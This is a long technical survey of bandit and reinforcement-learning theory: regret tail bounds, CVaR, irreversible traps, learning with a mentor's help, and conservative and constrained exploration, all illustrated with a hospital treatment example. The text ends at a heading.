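A learner's regret varies from run to run. A bound on expected regret limits the mean over runs, while a high-probability bound limits a quantile, so regret stays below it in all but the worst runs. A hospital that runs a single trial sees only one draw from this distribution, and its regret may be well above the mean.

### Why neither bound gives the other for free

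Learner 3 gives the poor treatment forever in 5% of runs and the best treatment in the rest. It satisfies every high-probability regret bound with δ = 0.05, for every number of patients at once, but its expected regret still grows by 10,000 cures per million patients. If the probability of getting stuck is δ, the expected regret is δ × (gap of the bad policy) × T. Dann and colleagues use this construction to prove that no high-probability bound, however small, implies sublinear expected regret.

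A high-probability bound does give a bound on the mean if δ is small enough. The regret can never exceed HT, so if it stays below B with probability at least 1 − δ, then

expected R(T) ≤ B + δHT

For a million patients and δ = 0.05, the second term is 50,000 cures. If the hospital knows that no treatment has a gap above 0.20, the term falls to 10,000, which is what Learner 3 loses. With δ = 1/T, the term is only H, or one cure. This change usually loosens the high-probability bound only modestly, because most bounds depend on δ only through ln(1/δ), which rises from 3.0 to 13.8. Proofs routinely use this step. For example, *Cascaded Gaps* (2022), which studies risk-sensitive learners, sets δ to 1/(HT) to turn a high-probability bound into a bound on expected regret.

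But the bonuses usually depend on δ, so the hospital has to choose δ before the run and needs to know roughly how many patients will come. If the run has no end, δHT eventually exceeds any limit, however small δ is.

In the other direction, Markov's inequality gives

probability that R(T) > x ≤ (expected R(T)) / x

The UCB algorithm loses about 990 cures on average over a million patients, so by Markov's inequality it loses more than 19,800 in at most 5% of runs and more than 99,000 in at most 1%. Dividing the failure probability by five multiplies the limit by five, whereas in a typical high-probability bound it adds only 1.6 to a logarithm. Markov's inequality holds for any learner, and it is nearly exact for the algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret.

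### How an unlucky start becomes a large loss

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study algorithms that match the minimum expected regret of Lai and Robbins, including its constant. For many kinds of reward, such as normally distributed ones, they prove that

probability that R(T) > x ≈ 1/x

for every x between a small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. The approximation ignores constants and logarithmic factors. A regret ten times as large is thus only about ten times less likely, until x approaches the largest possible loss.

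The cause is an unlucky start for the best action. KL-UCB, an upper confidence bound algorithm that reaches the Lai–Robbins minimum, shows how this happens. If a treatment has had n failures and no cures, its score for patient t is the highest cure rate p at which such a record would still have a probability of at least 1/t:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 1/t

Suppose that the hospital has two treatments, with cure rates of 0.60 and 0.58, and that the first n patients on the better one all fail to recover. The learner then gives the other treatment, whose score soon settles near 0.58. It returns to the better treatment only when that treatment's score rises above 0.58, which happens around patient

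t = (1/0.42)ⁿ

Each further failure has a probability of 0.40 and multiplies the wait by 1/0.42, or 2.38. After 16 failures in a row, which have a probability of 0.40¹⁶, or one in 2.3 million, the learner does not give the better treatment again until about patient 1,070,000. A wait of about a million patients therefore has a probability of roughly one in a million, and the same reasoning applies to shorter and longer waits.

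Unusually good results for the worse treatment are much less likely to cause a large regret. An overrated treatment gets more patients, whose results correct the estimate, while an underrated treatment gets few, so the error persists. To stay ahead for half of the run, the worse treatment would need unusually good results across half of all the patients, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T. Fan and Glynn prove that in runs with a large regret, the observed averages of the inferior actions are close to their true values.

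Expected regret can be small even when the probability of a regret above x falls only as 1/x. Expected regret is the area under the curve of that probability, and the area under 1/x from 1 to T is ln T. With a heavier tail such as 1/√x, the area would be about 2√T. An algorithm with the lowest possible expected regret therefore has about the heaviest tail that logarithmic regret allows. Fan and Glynn use this to give a new proof of the Lai–Robbins bound. If a learner explored even less, its tail would be heavier than 1/x on some problems, and its expected regret there would grow like a power of T.

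Simulations can easily miss the rare runs with very large regret. For two actions with normally distributed rewards, a standard deviation of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the regret after a million rounds is usually about 276, with a standard deviation of about 105. A regret of 1,000 means 10,000 tries of the worse action, and by the 1/x law the probability of a regret above that is roughly one in 10,000. If the whole distribution were normal, the probability would be less than one in a hundred billion. A researcher who simulates a hundred runs will probably not see a regret that large.

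### Rewards that escape the 1/x law

The exact power of x depends on how low the best action's early rewards can be. If rewards are normally distributed, they can be arbitrarily low. When the early rewards average far below the true means of both the best action and the runner-up, they are almost equally improbable under either mean. The low rewards that lead the learner to reject the best action are then about as improbable as those that would rule out an action with the runner-up's mean, and the power is exactly 1.

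With cures and failures, nothing is worse than an unbroken run of failures, and the better treatment is noticeably less likely to produce one. The power is

ln(1 − 0.60) / ln(1 − 0.58) = 1.06

for cure rates of 0.60 and 0.58, and 1.79 for 0.60 and 0.40. The tail is lighter than 1/x, but it still falls only like a power of x, and the power approaches 1 as the gap shrinks. Fan and Glynn confirmed this in simulations with binary rewards over 3,400 to 10,000 rounds.

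Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extend the analysis to rewards that do not follow a simple formula with one unknown parameter. They study a generalisation of KL-UCB that considers every reward distribution in a chosen class, such as all distributions on a known interval or all those with a known limit on their average squared size. Their main assumption is that misleading evidence becomes exponentially rare as data accumulate. They prove that the probability of choosing the second-best action more than x times falls at least as fast as 1/x. For the third-best action, it falls at least as fast as 1/x².

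The 1/x rate is exact for classes in which arbitrarily bad starts make two actions indistinguishable. Panda and Agrawal know of no such classes beyond those Fan and Glynn found. They show that the two classes in the example above lack this property, so a hospital that records outcomes on a bounded scale may face a lighter tail. How much lighter is still unknown in general, because their upper bound does not match Fan and Glynn's lower bound. If the scale has finitely many known values, such as a five-point rating of symptoms, the two bounds match and give the exact power.

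### Buying a lighter tail with exploration

Fan and Glynn's remedy is to explore more by multiplying the exploration term by 1 + b, where the user chooses b. The probability of a regret above x then falls at least as fast as 1/x^(1+b). With b = 1, the learner in the example above treats a cure rate as possible if the record would have a probability of at least 1/t² under it, instead of 1/t. After 16 failures, it returns to the better treatment at about patient 1,030 instead of 1,070,000. It now abandons that treatment for a million patients only after about 32 failures in a row, which has a probability of about one in 5 trillion.

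Achieving the lighter tail also increases expected regret by a factor of 1 + b in the long run. For the usual three treatments and a million patients, b = 1 raises the Lai–Robbins minimum from about 370 lost cures to about 730. Fan and Glynn prove that no algorithm can achieve the lighter tail on every problem with a smaller increase.

Many hospitals would make this trade-off without noticing if they used the standard UCB1 algorithm. UCB1 has to work for any rewards between 0 and 1, and its bonus is twice as wide as the usual one for such rewards. This corresponds to b = 3, so by Fan and Glynn's analysis its tail falls at least as fast as 1/x⁴. UCB1 tries the poor treatment more often, but it is much less likely to abandon the best one.

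Extra exploration also protects against mistaken assumptions about the rewards. Without it, if normally distributed rewards have twice the variance that the algorithm assumes, the power of x falls from 1 to 1/2, and expected regret grows at least roughly like √T. Setting b = 1 keeps expected regret logarithmic as long as the true variance is at most twice the assumed one. Cures that come in streaks also lower the power. Fan and Glynn give an example in which the best action succeeds 80% of the time overall, but 87.5% of the time after a success and 50% after a failure. With a gap of 0.10, the power is 0.58, compared with 1.34 if the outcomes were independent.

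Making the tail of the regret distribution much lighter requires giving up logarithmic expected regret. *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) derives the best possible tail for learners whose expected regret on a problem with fixed gaps may grow like T^β, where β is between 0 and 1.

| Exploration | Expected regret with fixed gaps | Probability of regret above x |
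|---|---|---|
| Lai–Robbins minimum (Fan and Glynn) | Order ln T | About 1/x for normally distributed rewards |
| 1 + b times that minimum (Fan and Glynn) | 1 + b times as much | 1/x^(1+b) or less |
| Order T^β, with T known (Simchi-Levi and colleagues) | Order T^β | About e^(−T^β) |
| Order T^β, with T unknown (Simchi-Levi and colleagues) | Order T^β | About e^(−x^β) |

For β = 1/2 and a million patients, T^β is 1,000, so a large loss is practically impossible. The expected regret is also of order 1,000, whereas ln T is 14. For a billion patients, the values are about 31,600 and 21. These figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, but the gap widens as the run gets longer. A light tail does not worsen the growth rate on the hardest problems, where regret grows like √T for every algorithm. A hospital that relies only on a minimax bound can therefore have a light tail without weakening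 the growth rate of its guarantee.

The last two rows differ because a learner that doesn't know T explores around patient x only as much as a run of length x requires. An unlucky start can therefore mislead it, and it may lose about x cures before it recovers. For β = 1/2, a million patients and a loss of 10,000 cures, the exponent is about 100 if the learner doesn't know T and 1,000 if it does.

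### Tasks with several steps

These results are all about bandit problems. Khodadadian and Moharrami (2025), in *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first tail bounds for optimistic algorithms in tabular tasks with episodes. They point out that most earlier theorems give a bound for one δ chosen in advance, which describes a single point of the regret distribution.

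Their main algorithm resembles UCB-VI, but the logarithm in its bonus is replaced by T^α, where the user picks α between 0 and 1. The bonus is therefore much larger late in a long run. They assume that the learner knows the rewards and that every suboptimal action, in every state and at every step, is worse than the best one by at least some amount g. Leaving out constants, the regret then concentrates around or below a baseline of order

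H³SA(S + T^α)/g

and two kinds of bad luck can push it further up.

- The states that the learner happens to reach vary from episode to episode. The probability that this raises the regret by x is about e^(−x²/(H³T)), which falls very fast once x is well above √(H³T).
- The transition estimates may be so wrong that the optimistic values fall below the true ones. The learner may then neglect a good action, as in the bandit example. The larger bonus makes the probability of this about e^(−T^α), whereas a logarithmic bonus would leave it at a power of 1/T.

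The tail therefore falls like a normal distribution up to a threshold of about H^(3/2) T^((1+α)/2), and beyond that the probability is at most about e^(−T^α). A version of the algorithm that does not know T has a slightly heavier tail, of order e^(−(x/H)^α), beyond its threshold. Khodadadian and Moharrami also prove similar bounds for an optimistic form of Q-learning.

In exchange for the lighter tail, expected regret may again grow faster, like T^α instead of ln T. The constants are also large. For 10 states, 3 actions, 5 steps, g = 0.1 and α = 1/2, with the bonus's other parameter set to 1, the baseline exceeds the greatest possible loss for about the first 900 billion episodes. The theorem shows that a learner can have a light tail in tasks with several steps, but it gives no useful bound on the probability of a large loss in a run of realistic length. It also does not determine how heavy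 the tail is for UCB-VI with its usual bonus.

### The average of the worst runs

A quantile limits how often the regret is large but not how large it is in those cases. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the mean regret over the worst share q of runs, where the user chooses q. Learner 3 has lost either nothing or 2,000 cures after 10,000 patients. Its CVaR is 2,000 for the worst 5% of runs and 1,000 for the worst 10%. For all runs it is 100, the expected regret.

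CVaR can show a heavy tail that a high-probability bound does not. Suppose regret exceeds x with probability 1/x for 1 ≤ x < 1,000,000, and never exceeds 1,000,000. Its mean is then about 15, and it is at most 20 in 95% of runs, so a high-probability bound of 20 with δ = 0.05 is correct. But the CVaR, the average regret in the worst 5% of runs, is about 236.

Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, show how to get a CVaR bound from a high-probability one. If the regret stays below B with probability at least 1 − δ, then

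CVaR for the worst share q ≤ B + δHT/q

When q = 1, this is the earlier conversion to expected regret. Setting δ to q/(HT) keeps the last term at 1. Controlling the worst 5% of runs instead of the mean requires a δ 20 times smaller, which adds only about 3 to ln(1/δ).

Bongole and colleagues apply this to a version of UCB-VI in tasks with known rewards and the same transition probabilities at every step. For long runs, their upper bound has the usual order of H√(SAT), multiplied by about ln(1/q) when q is small. They also prove a lower bound for a task with three states, in which the first action decides the reward for the rest of the episode. They draw the task at random from the distribution least favourable to the learner, so CVaR also averages over the choice of task. For three states, the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of √(ln(1/q)), apart from constants and other logarithms.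 This factor is 1.7 for the worst 5% of runs and 2.6 for the worst 0.1%.

The upper bound only becomes useful in very long runs, because it also contains a term with a constant of 2,500. In the example with 10 states, 3 actions and 5 steps, the bound on the mean drops below the greatest possible loss after about 13 billion episodes. The logarithm is about 56 by then, so adding 3 to it for the worst 5% of runs makes little difference.

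### One trial or ten thousand copies

A clinical trial runs once, so a low average regret over hypothetical repetitions does not help the patients in a trial that goes badly. The hospital should ask for a high-probability bound and set δ to the probability of a very bad trial that it is willing to accept. If the size of the loss in a bad trial also matters, CVaR is the better measure. The number of patients, T, is usually planned in advance, so the hospital can set δ near 1/T and control the mean regret as well.

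Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of a health app, each of which learns separately which reminders help its user. A high-probability regret bound with δ = 0.05 would allow about 500 copies to exceed the bound by any amount. The company's total loss is the sum over all copies, so expected regret is the natural measure of it.

A heavy tail makes the expected regret a poor forecast even of the total over 10,000 copies. In the 1/x example, the standard deviation of one copy's regret is about 1,400. The average over 10,000 copies still has a standard deviation of about 14, almost as large as the mean of 15, so a few copies could account for much of the total loss. If the tail fell like 1/x² instead, the standard deviation would be about 5 for one copy and 0.05 for the average. The company would therefore have good reason to explore more to get the lighter tail, even though it cares only about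 the total.

Users may see this differently from the company. Someone whose copy stops sending the most helpful reminder after a few unlucky days gains nothing from the other 9,999 copies. For that person the app is a single run, just as the trial is for the hospital. If the copies pool their data and learn one common policy, the company cannot rely on averaging either, because one unlucky start can mislead all of them.

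## Mistakes that cannot be undone or offset

A learner with unusually high regret can still recover, because it can give the next patient the best treatment. But some mistakes are final. A wrong dose can kill a patient, and careless use of an antibiotic can leave a hospital with resistant bacteria for years. The guarantees described so far offer little protection against such mistakes, because their proofs assume that the learner can always try again.

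### Resets and reachable states

In episodic theorems, such as those for UCB-VI and UBEV, the learner can try again after a mistake because the environment resets after H steps. Theorems for tasks that never reset, such as the one for UCRL2, usually assume that the learner can get from every state to every other. This rules out traps, states where no later action can recover the lost reward.

Episodic theorems allow traps inside an episode. In the hard example for PAC bounds, dropping out of the good state reduces the learner's reward for that episode by at most H, and R-MAX may drop out many times while it learns. If dropping out stands for a patient's death, the reset gives the learner a new patient but does not bring back the one who died. The hospital could give death a large negative reward, but the bounds grow in proportion to the range of the rewards, so if a death counts as much as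 1,000 failed treatments, the regret bound, measured in failed treatments, becomes about 1,000 times as large.

Other damage carries over from one patient to the next. Each patient starts a new episode, but resistant bacteria stay on the wards, so the environment does not fully reset and the episodic theorems do not apply.

### Two problems that no learner can tell apart

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a minimal example. An agent starts in a state where action a gives a reward of 1 and keeps it there. Action b moves it to another state, where the reward is 0 forever, whatever it does. In a second problem, the two actions swap roles.

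Before its first action the agent has no data, so it picks action a with the same probability p in both problems. It enters the trap with probability 1 − p in the original and p in the twin, and one of these is at least 1/2. In that problem, its expected regret over a million steps is at least about 500,000. Later data cannot help, because every action in the trap gives the same reward.

How bad this looks depends on the criterion. Suppose the agent enters the trap on its first step. Its regret, measured against an agent that chose correctly, grows by 1 at every step. Kakade's mistake count compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state, so it records a single mistake. A trapped agent also counts as optimal under the definitions of Lattimore and Hutter, whatever policy it follows. Kosoy points out that some regret bounds also compare the agent only with the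 best policy still available after its earlier mistakes, so a trapped agent can have sublinear regret.

Sticking to a familiar action does not solve the problem either. Suppose a hospital's standard drug cures 50% of patients, and the first use of a new antibiotic would permanently change the bacteria on the wards. In one version of the world, the cure rate then rises to 90% for all patients, and in the other it falls to 10%. If the hospital first uses the antibiotic on patient τ, it loses an average of 0.4 cures per patient from then on in the bad version, and 0.4 cures for each earlier patient in the good version. Over T patients, the two losses add up to 0.4T, whatever τ is. The data look the same in both versions until the first use, so the hospital cannot choose τ based on which version is true. Its expected loss is therefore at least 0.2T in at least one version, or 200,000 cures per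 million patients.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues call this kind of dilemma the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). An untried action may lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it.

Standard algorithms risk entering traps. An optimistic learner gives untried actions the highest score, so it enters a trap at the first opportunity. A learner that picks one of three actions at random 1% of the time takes each of them by chance about once in 300 steps. If a trap is one action away from its usual state, it has about a 3.5% chance of avoiding the trap for 1,000 steps.

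### Trying everything, including destruction

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. The theorem covers strongly asymptotically optimal agents, whose value approaches the best still achievable in every computable environment.

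The proof first shows that such an agent must try everything, by an argument like Lattimore and Hutter's about long runs of "down". Suppose the agent pulls a certain lever 41 times and then never again, although it keeps having the chance. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the 42nd pull. The agent would never find this out, so its value in that environment would stay below the optimum. This contradicts its optimality, so it must pull the lever infinitely often. The same argument works for any computable sequence of actions in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

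Suppose that in some recurring situation a sequence of actions destroys the agent with probability at least 1%. The agent keeps trying that sequence, so its chance of surviving 1,000 tries is at most about one in 23,000, and its chance of surviving forever is zero. It can avoid destruction only if it stops getting opportunities to try the sequence, which the paper calls incapacitation. A person confined to a room without dangerous objects is incapacitated in this sense.

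The proof needs one assumption about the true environment, called "No Heaven", which is that the agent's value does not approach the maximum possible. An agent that already earned nearly the maximum forever would have no reason to look for more. According to the paper, the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption. A slightly weaker result holds for weakly asymptotically optimal agents, which only have to do well on average over time. For these agents, any disaster that stays within reach for a positive share of the time eventually happens.

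The theorem puts no limit on how long an agent can survive, so that could be longer than anyone cares about. It also applies only to agents that consider every computable environment possible. A learner that assumes a finite list of states can rule out a lever that pays off on the 42nd pull, but it still faces Kosoy's two-action problem.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter conclude that asymptotic optimality is the wrong goal in dangerous environments. As a child, one of them wondered whether jumping from a great height would let him fly. He sensibly never tried it, even though he might be missing something wonderful as a result.

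An agent that weighs the odds can make the same choice. In one of their examples, a safe action pays 0.5 at every step, and another action pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 afterwards, if that date ever comes. A Bayesian agent, which assigns probabilities to the possible dates, tries the second action early on. If it fails at step 100, the agent gives the hypothesis that it will never pay a probability of at least 102/103. With a discount factor of 0.9, another try is then worth at most

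(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

This is less than 0.5, so the agent stops exploring. It gives up any guarantee of finding the best action, and its safety depends on its initial probabilities being sensible.

### Asking a mentor for help

Kosoy argues that nobody can avoid traps without prior knowledge. People often have this knowledge but cannot write it all down, so an obvious solution is to let the learner ask them.

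*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do at any step. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe at that step, and the product of the payoffs is the overall probability of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes the payoffs. Its regret is the mentor's overall probability of avoiding catastrophe minus its own.

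When regret measures the extra risk of catastrophe, its total over all steps has to shrink to zero as the number of steps T grows. The usual goal of sublinear total regret is too weak, because it only requires the average extra risk per step to tend to zero. An agent that takes an extra risk of 1/√T at each step meets that goal, but over a million steps it takes a risk of 0.001 a million times and is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

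Even with a perfectly safe mentor, the goal cannot be achieved in general. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many small sections, each with its own safe action. The agent learns nothing about the other sections by asking about one. With 31,600 sections and 1,000 questions over a million steps, the agent has to guess in at least about 97% of the sections. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of about 1 in 126,000, and the agent makes nearly 500,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 2%, compared with 100% for the mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, any agent that asks about a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps T grows.

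The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when there is no danger. This also requires local generalization, which means that if the mentor's action in one state is safe, using it in another state adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the states, for some constant L. For example, an action that is safe for a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as safe for a 3.1 mm spot.

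The newer version of the algorithm, by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, predicts what the mentor would do and updates its predictions with the mentor's answers to questions asked at random times. Before acting on a prediction, it looks for a similar state in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.

Suppose T is a million steps and each state is described by one number. Two states then count as "similar" if they are within 0.001 of each other. Asking about 31,600 random questions keeps the number of wrong predictions near 32, ignoring logarithms and the complexity of the policy class. Each wrong prediction adds a risk of at most 0.001L, because there is always a similar state within that distance. The total extra risk is about 0.03L, and it shrinks as T grows.

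The guarantee also extends from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with traps and no resets. Ending up in a different state from the mentor can lose the agent at most the reward of the whole run, so the loss of reward is at most about T times the total extra risk of doing so. With a total risk of 0.03L, this is about 30,000L out of a million. Both the bound on the loss and the number of questions grow more slowly than T.

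However, the number of questions grows almost as fast as T when states need many numbers to describe them. For n numbers, the share of steps with a question in the theorem is about T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring other factors.

| Numbers describing a state | Share of steps with a question, T = 1 million | Share of steps with a question, T = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 32% | 18% |
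| 10 | 53% | 39% |

With ten numbers, the share falls to 1% only after about 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a set of earlier examples would help, because the agent currently starts with no knowledge and learns only from its questions. They also acknowledge that the algorithm needs a perfect way to detect unfamiliar states, which nobody has built.

This regret compares the agent with the mentor, not with the best policy, so an agent that follows the mentor into Hell has no regret.

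Mentee, an agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, can outperform its mentor. It lets the mentor act when it expects to learn a lot by doing so, and otherwise does what seems best. If Mentee looks only a bounded distance ahead, then in the limit it performs at least as well as the mentor in any computable environment. Its probability of handing over control tends to zero. They tested Mentee in a simulated 10 × 10 grid in which about a fifth of the squares were permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and let the mentor act on about 7% of the steps. The guarantee does not ensure complete safety, because Mentee may still generalise badly and walk into a trap when acting on its own.

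### Delegating to an advisor

Kosoy's agent can also delegate a step to an advisor, but it aims for the best policy. In every state, the advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take a long-term optimal action with probability above some ε. It may otherwise choose at random, so an agent that always delegates could perform very badly.

The agent starts with a list of N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. At regular intervals it draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor could have taken that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers plausible, and delegates to the advisor if not. Actions that pass this check are safe because the advisor avoids traps. The agent drops hypotheses whose probability becomes very small,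 so there is a small risk that it drops the true one and then misjudges an action.

Kosoy measures the length of the task by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Regret grows as the 3/4 power of this length, and the number of delegations grows as the 1/4 power. For a length of a million, these powers are about 31,600 and 32. The agent needs far less help than the mentor algorithms do.

The factors in front of these powers are large. For 10 hypotheses, 3 actions and an advisor that takes an optimal action at least 10% of the time, the regret bound exceeds the largest possible loss for tasks shorter than about 30 million steps, even if an unspecified constant equals 1. With the same values, the bound on delegations for a million steps is about 12,800, not 32. The bounds also require that the user fix γ in advance, that the numbers of states and hypotheses be finite, and that the true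 environment be one of the hypotheses.

### Staying close to a safe baseline

Many hospitals don't have an expert available at every step but do have a standard treatment they trust. *Conservative exploration* uses this treatment as a baseline. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires the learner to keep its regret low without ever falling significantly behind the baseline in total performance. A standard algorithm proposes a policy, and the learner runs it only if past rewards have built up a large enough budget to cover the possible loss. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

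Suppose the standard treatment cures 58% of patients, and the hospital wants at least 95% of the cures this treatment would have produced. An untried treatment might cure nobody. After 19 patients on the standard treatment, the learner can give the untried one to one patient, since 19 is 95% of 20. After a million patients on the standard treatment, it could give a useless treatment to 52,600 people in a row without breaking the rule.

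*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires the policy used in each episode to have an expected reward not much worse than the baseline's. The learner cannot use good results in earlier episodes to justify a worse policy later. If each episode is one patient's treatment, this protects every patient to the same degree, but it limits how boldly the learner can experiment.

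A budget does not protect against traps. If, after a million patients, the hospital reaches a state in which no treatment works, it still meets the 95% rule for another 52,600 patients, then breaks it permanently. The 2020 paper notes that in tasks without resets, a learner cannot guarantee that it will never do worse than the baseline, because its own choices may lead to states that the baseline would never have reached. Returning to the baseline policy may not restore good performance. The method is therefore safe only if the hospital already knows that the baseline works in every state the learner can reach.

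### Constraints with and without cancellation

A baseline limits how much reward the learner gives up while it learns. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) explains that a constrained Markov decision process instead restricts the optimal policy, and that the restriction may be unrelated to the reward. For example, the hospital may require that at most 10% of patients have a severe side effect.

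Many theorems limit the total violation, which adds up the amounts by which the policies exceed the limit. A policy below the limit contributes a negative amount. Suppose that the limit is a 10% rate of severe side effects, and a learner alternates between a policy with a 20% rate and one with a 0% rate. The total violation is zero, although half the patients face twice the permitted risk. The strong violation counts negative terms as zero, which gives 0.10 × 500,000 = 50,000 over a million patients. Strong regret also counts negative terms as zero, so a policy that breaks the limit to earn extra reward cannot offset one that earns too little.

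The standard methods that Kitamura and colleagues tested oscillate in a similar way, because they raise the penalty for side effects when the current policy exceeds the limit and lower it when the policy is below it. The strong regret and strong violation of their own algorithm both grow like T^(6/7).

Zuo, Wang and He (2026) reduce the violation much further in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, aims for a limit stricter than the real one by a safety margin that shrinks like t^(−1/6) as the episode number t grows. The violation in an episode is at most the learner's remaining error minus the margin, or zero if the margin is larger. They choose the margin so that it shrinks no faster than any of the errors. From some episode on, the margin covers the errors, so the strong violation over all T episodes stays constant apart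 from logarithmic factors.

The margin also reduces the reward in every episode. After a million episodes, the margin is still a tenth of its initial size. The strong regret grows like T^(5/6), which is 100,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T. Other algorithms achieve √T for both strong regret and strong violation, but have no guarantee for the final policy.

The theorem assumes a finite list of states and at least one policy that satisfies the limits with room to spare (the Slater condition). The constant can be very large because, in the proof, the violation can be as high as H in every episode of an initial phase whose length grows at least like H⁹. For H = 5, this is about 2 million episodes, before other factors. Zuo and colleagues ran FlexDOME on random tasks with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, and it was the only algorithm that kept the violation near zero throughout.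 But they multiplied the safety margin by 0.00001 to speed up learning, so the experiment does not test the margin that the theorem requires.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves a last-iterate bound for tasks with too many states to list. Unlike a ULI guarantee, this bound covers only the final policy. The paper assumes the Slater condition and, in the main case, that rewards, side effects and transition probabilities are linear in known features. The final policy then loses at most about ε in reward and exceeds each limit by at most about ε, plus an error that depends on how well the learner can represent its policies.

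When the number of states is finite, the method needs a number of episodes that grows like 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε¹⁴ in an earlier analysis. For ε = 0.1, that is a factor of a million instead of 100 trillion. The new bound also contains a factor of H¹⁶, which is about 150 billion for H = 5. If the safest policy stays within the limits by only a small margin, the method needs even more episodes, because their number grows with the inverse sixth power of that margin.

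A hospital needs the guarantee of Tran and colleagues if it trains in a simulator and deploys a single policy, but if it trains on patients it needs a limit on every episode, as in the theorem of Zuo and colleagues. Both theorems assume that each episode resets, and both limit average costs. Zuo and colleagues give automated anaesthesia as an example in which a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. A constant total still allows a few breaches, so if even one is too many, the total has to shrink towards zero, as in the mentor model of Plaut, Zhu and Russell.

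### Evidence that a deployment has no traps

As in the antibiotic example, a learner cannot establish from its own experience that an action it has never taken is safe. The evidence has to come from people who have already tried the action or from knowledge of how the system works.

Earlier trials can only rule out traps that are reasonably likely. If an action has had no lasting effect in n independent trials, the hospital can be 95% sure that the risk of such an effect is below about 3/n per use. Suppose the learner will take this action a million times, and the hospital accepts a 1% chance of a trap over the whole run. The risk per use must then be below one in 100 million, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million trials without a lasting effect.

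Knowing how a reset works can be much stronger evidence that it is complete. An engineer who restores a simulator from a saved copy knows that nothing in it carries over to the next run. In a real hospital, each patient may leave something behind, such as resistant bacteria, used-up supplies or a loss of trust, and the reset is incomplete if any of this affects later patients. A simulator resets perfectly but may lack a trap that exists in reality, as Kosoy warns.

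The evidence also has to cover combinations of actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if asked to approve it. Two drugs that are safe separately may be fatal together. Ten permitted drugs make 45 pairs and 120 triples, so the hospital needs evidence about each combination or has to forbid the untried ones.

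## How far the bounds reach real systems

Even if every reset is complete and there are no traps, a theorem is useful to a hospital only if its assumptions hold and the hospital can collect as much data as the bound requires.

### Patients needed for a moderate task

Suppose a treatment programme distinguishes 100 patient states and chooses one of 5 treatments each week for 20 weeks. Each symptom-free week earns a reward of 1, so a tolerance ε of 0.5 means losing at most half a symptom-free week per patient on average. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the minimax rate SAH³/ε² gives 16 million patients, or 1,600 for each of the 10,000 combinations of state, treatment and week.

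Late-stage drug trials usually enrol between a few hundred and a few thousand patients, and the largest enrol tens of thousands. For 10,000 patients, the same formula gives a tolerance of 20, which is the largest possible gap, so it guarantees nothing. Getting within 5% of the maximum reward takes about 400 × SAH patients in the worst case, so 10,000 patients are enough for about 25 combinations, such as two treatments, three kinds of patient and four decisions. A better algorithm would not help on the hardest tasks of that size, because the lower bound has the same form.

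UCB-VI's regret bound contains an additional term, S²AH³, which is 400 million here. This term stops dominating only after S³AH³ episodes, or 40 billion. By then the bound on the average gap is about 0.02, so the proof established the optimal rate only for tolerances far stricter than the 0.5 that the hospital wants. MVP's bound does not contain the extra term, which changes the figures as follows.

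| Ignoring constants and logarithms | UCB-VI | MVP |
|---|---|---|
| Bound falls below the largest possible loss | After 20 million episodes | After 10,000 episodes |
| Bound on the average gap reaches 0.5 | After 920 million episodes | After 16 million episodes |
| Bound has the optimal rate | After 40 billion episodes | From the first episode |

Including the fifth power of the logarithm from the published MVP bound, with a constant of 1, raises the 10,000 episodes in the first row to about a trillion. Chen and colleagues' proof uses a logarithmic factor with a constant of 40,000, which raises the figure to about 7 × 10¹⁶. Removing the burn-in settled which growth rate is achievable at every tolerance, but it did not give a number a hospital could use to plan a trial.

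### Too many states to list

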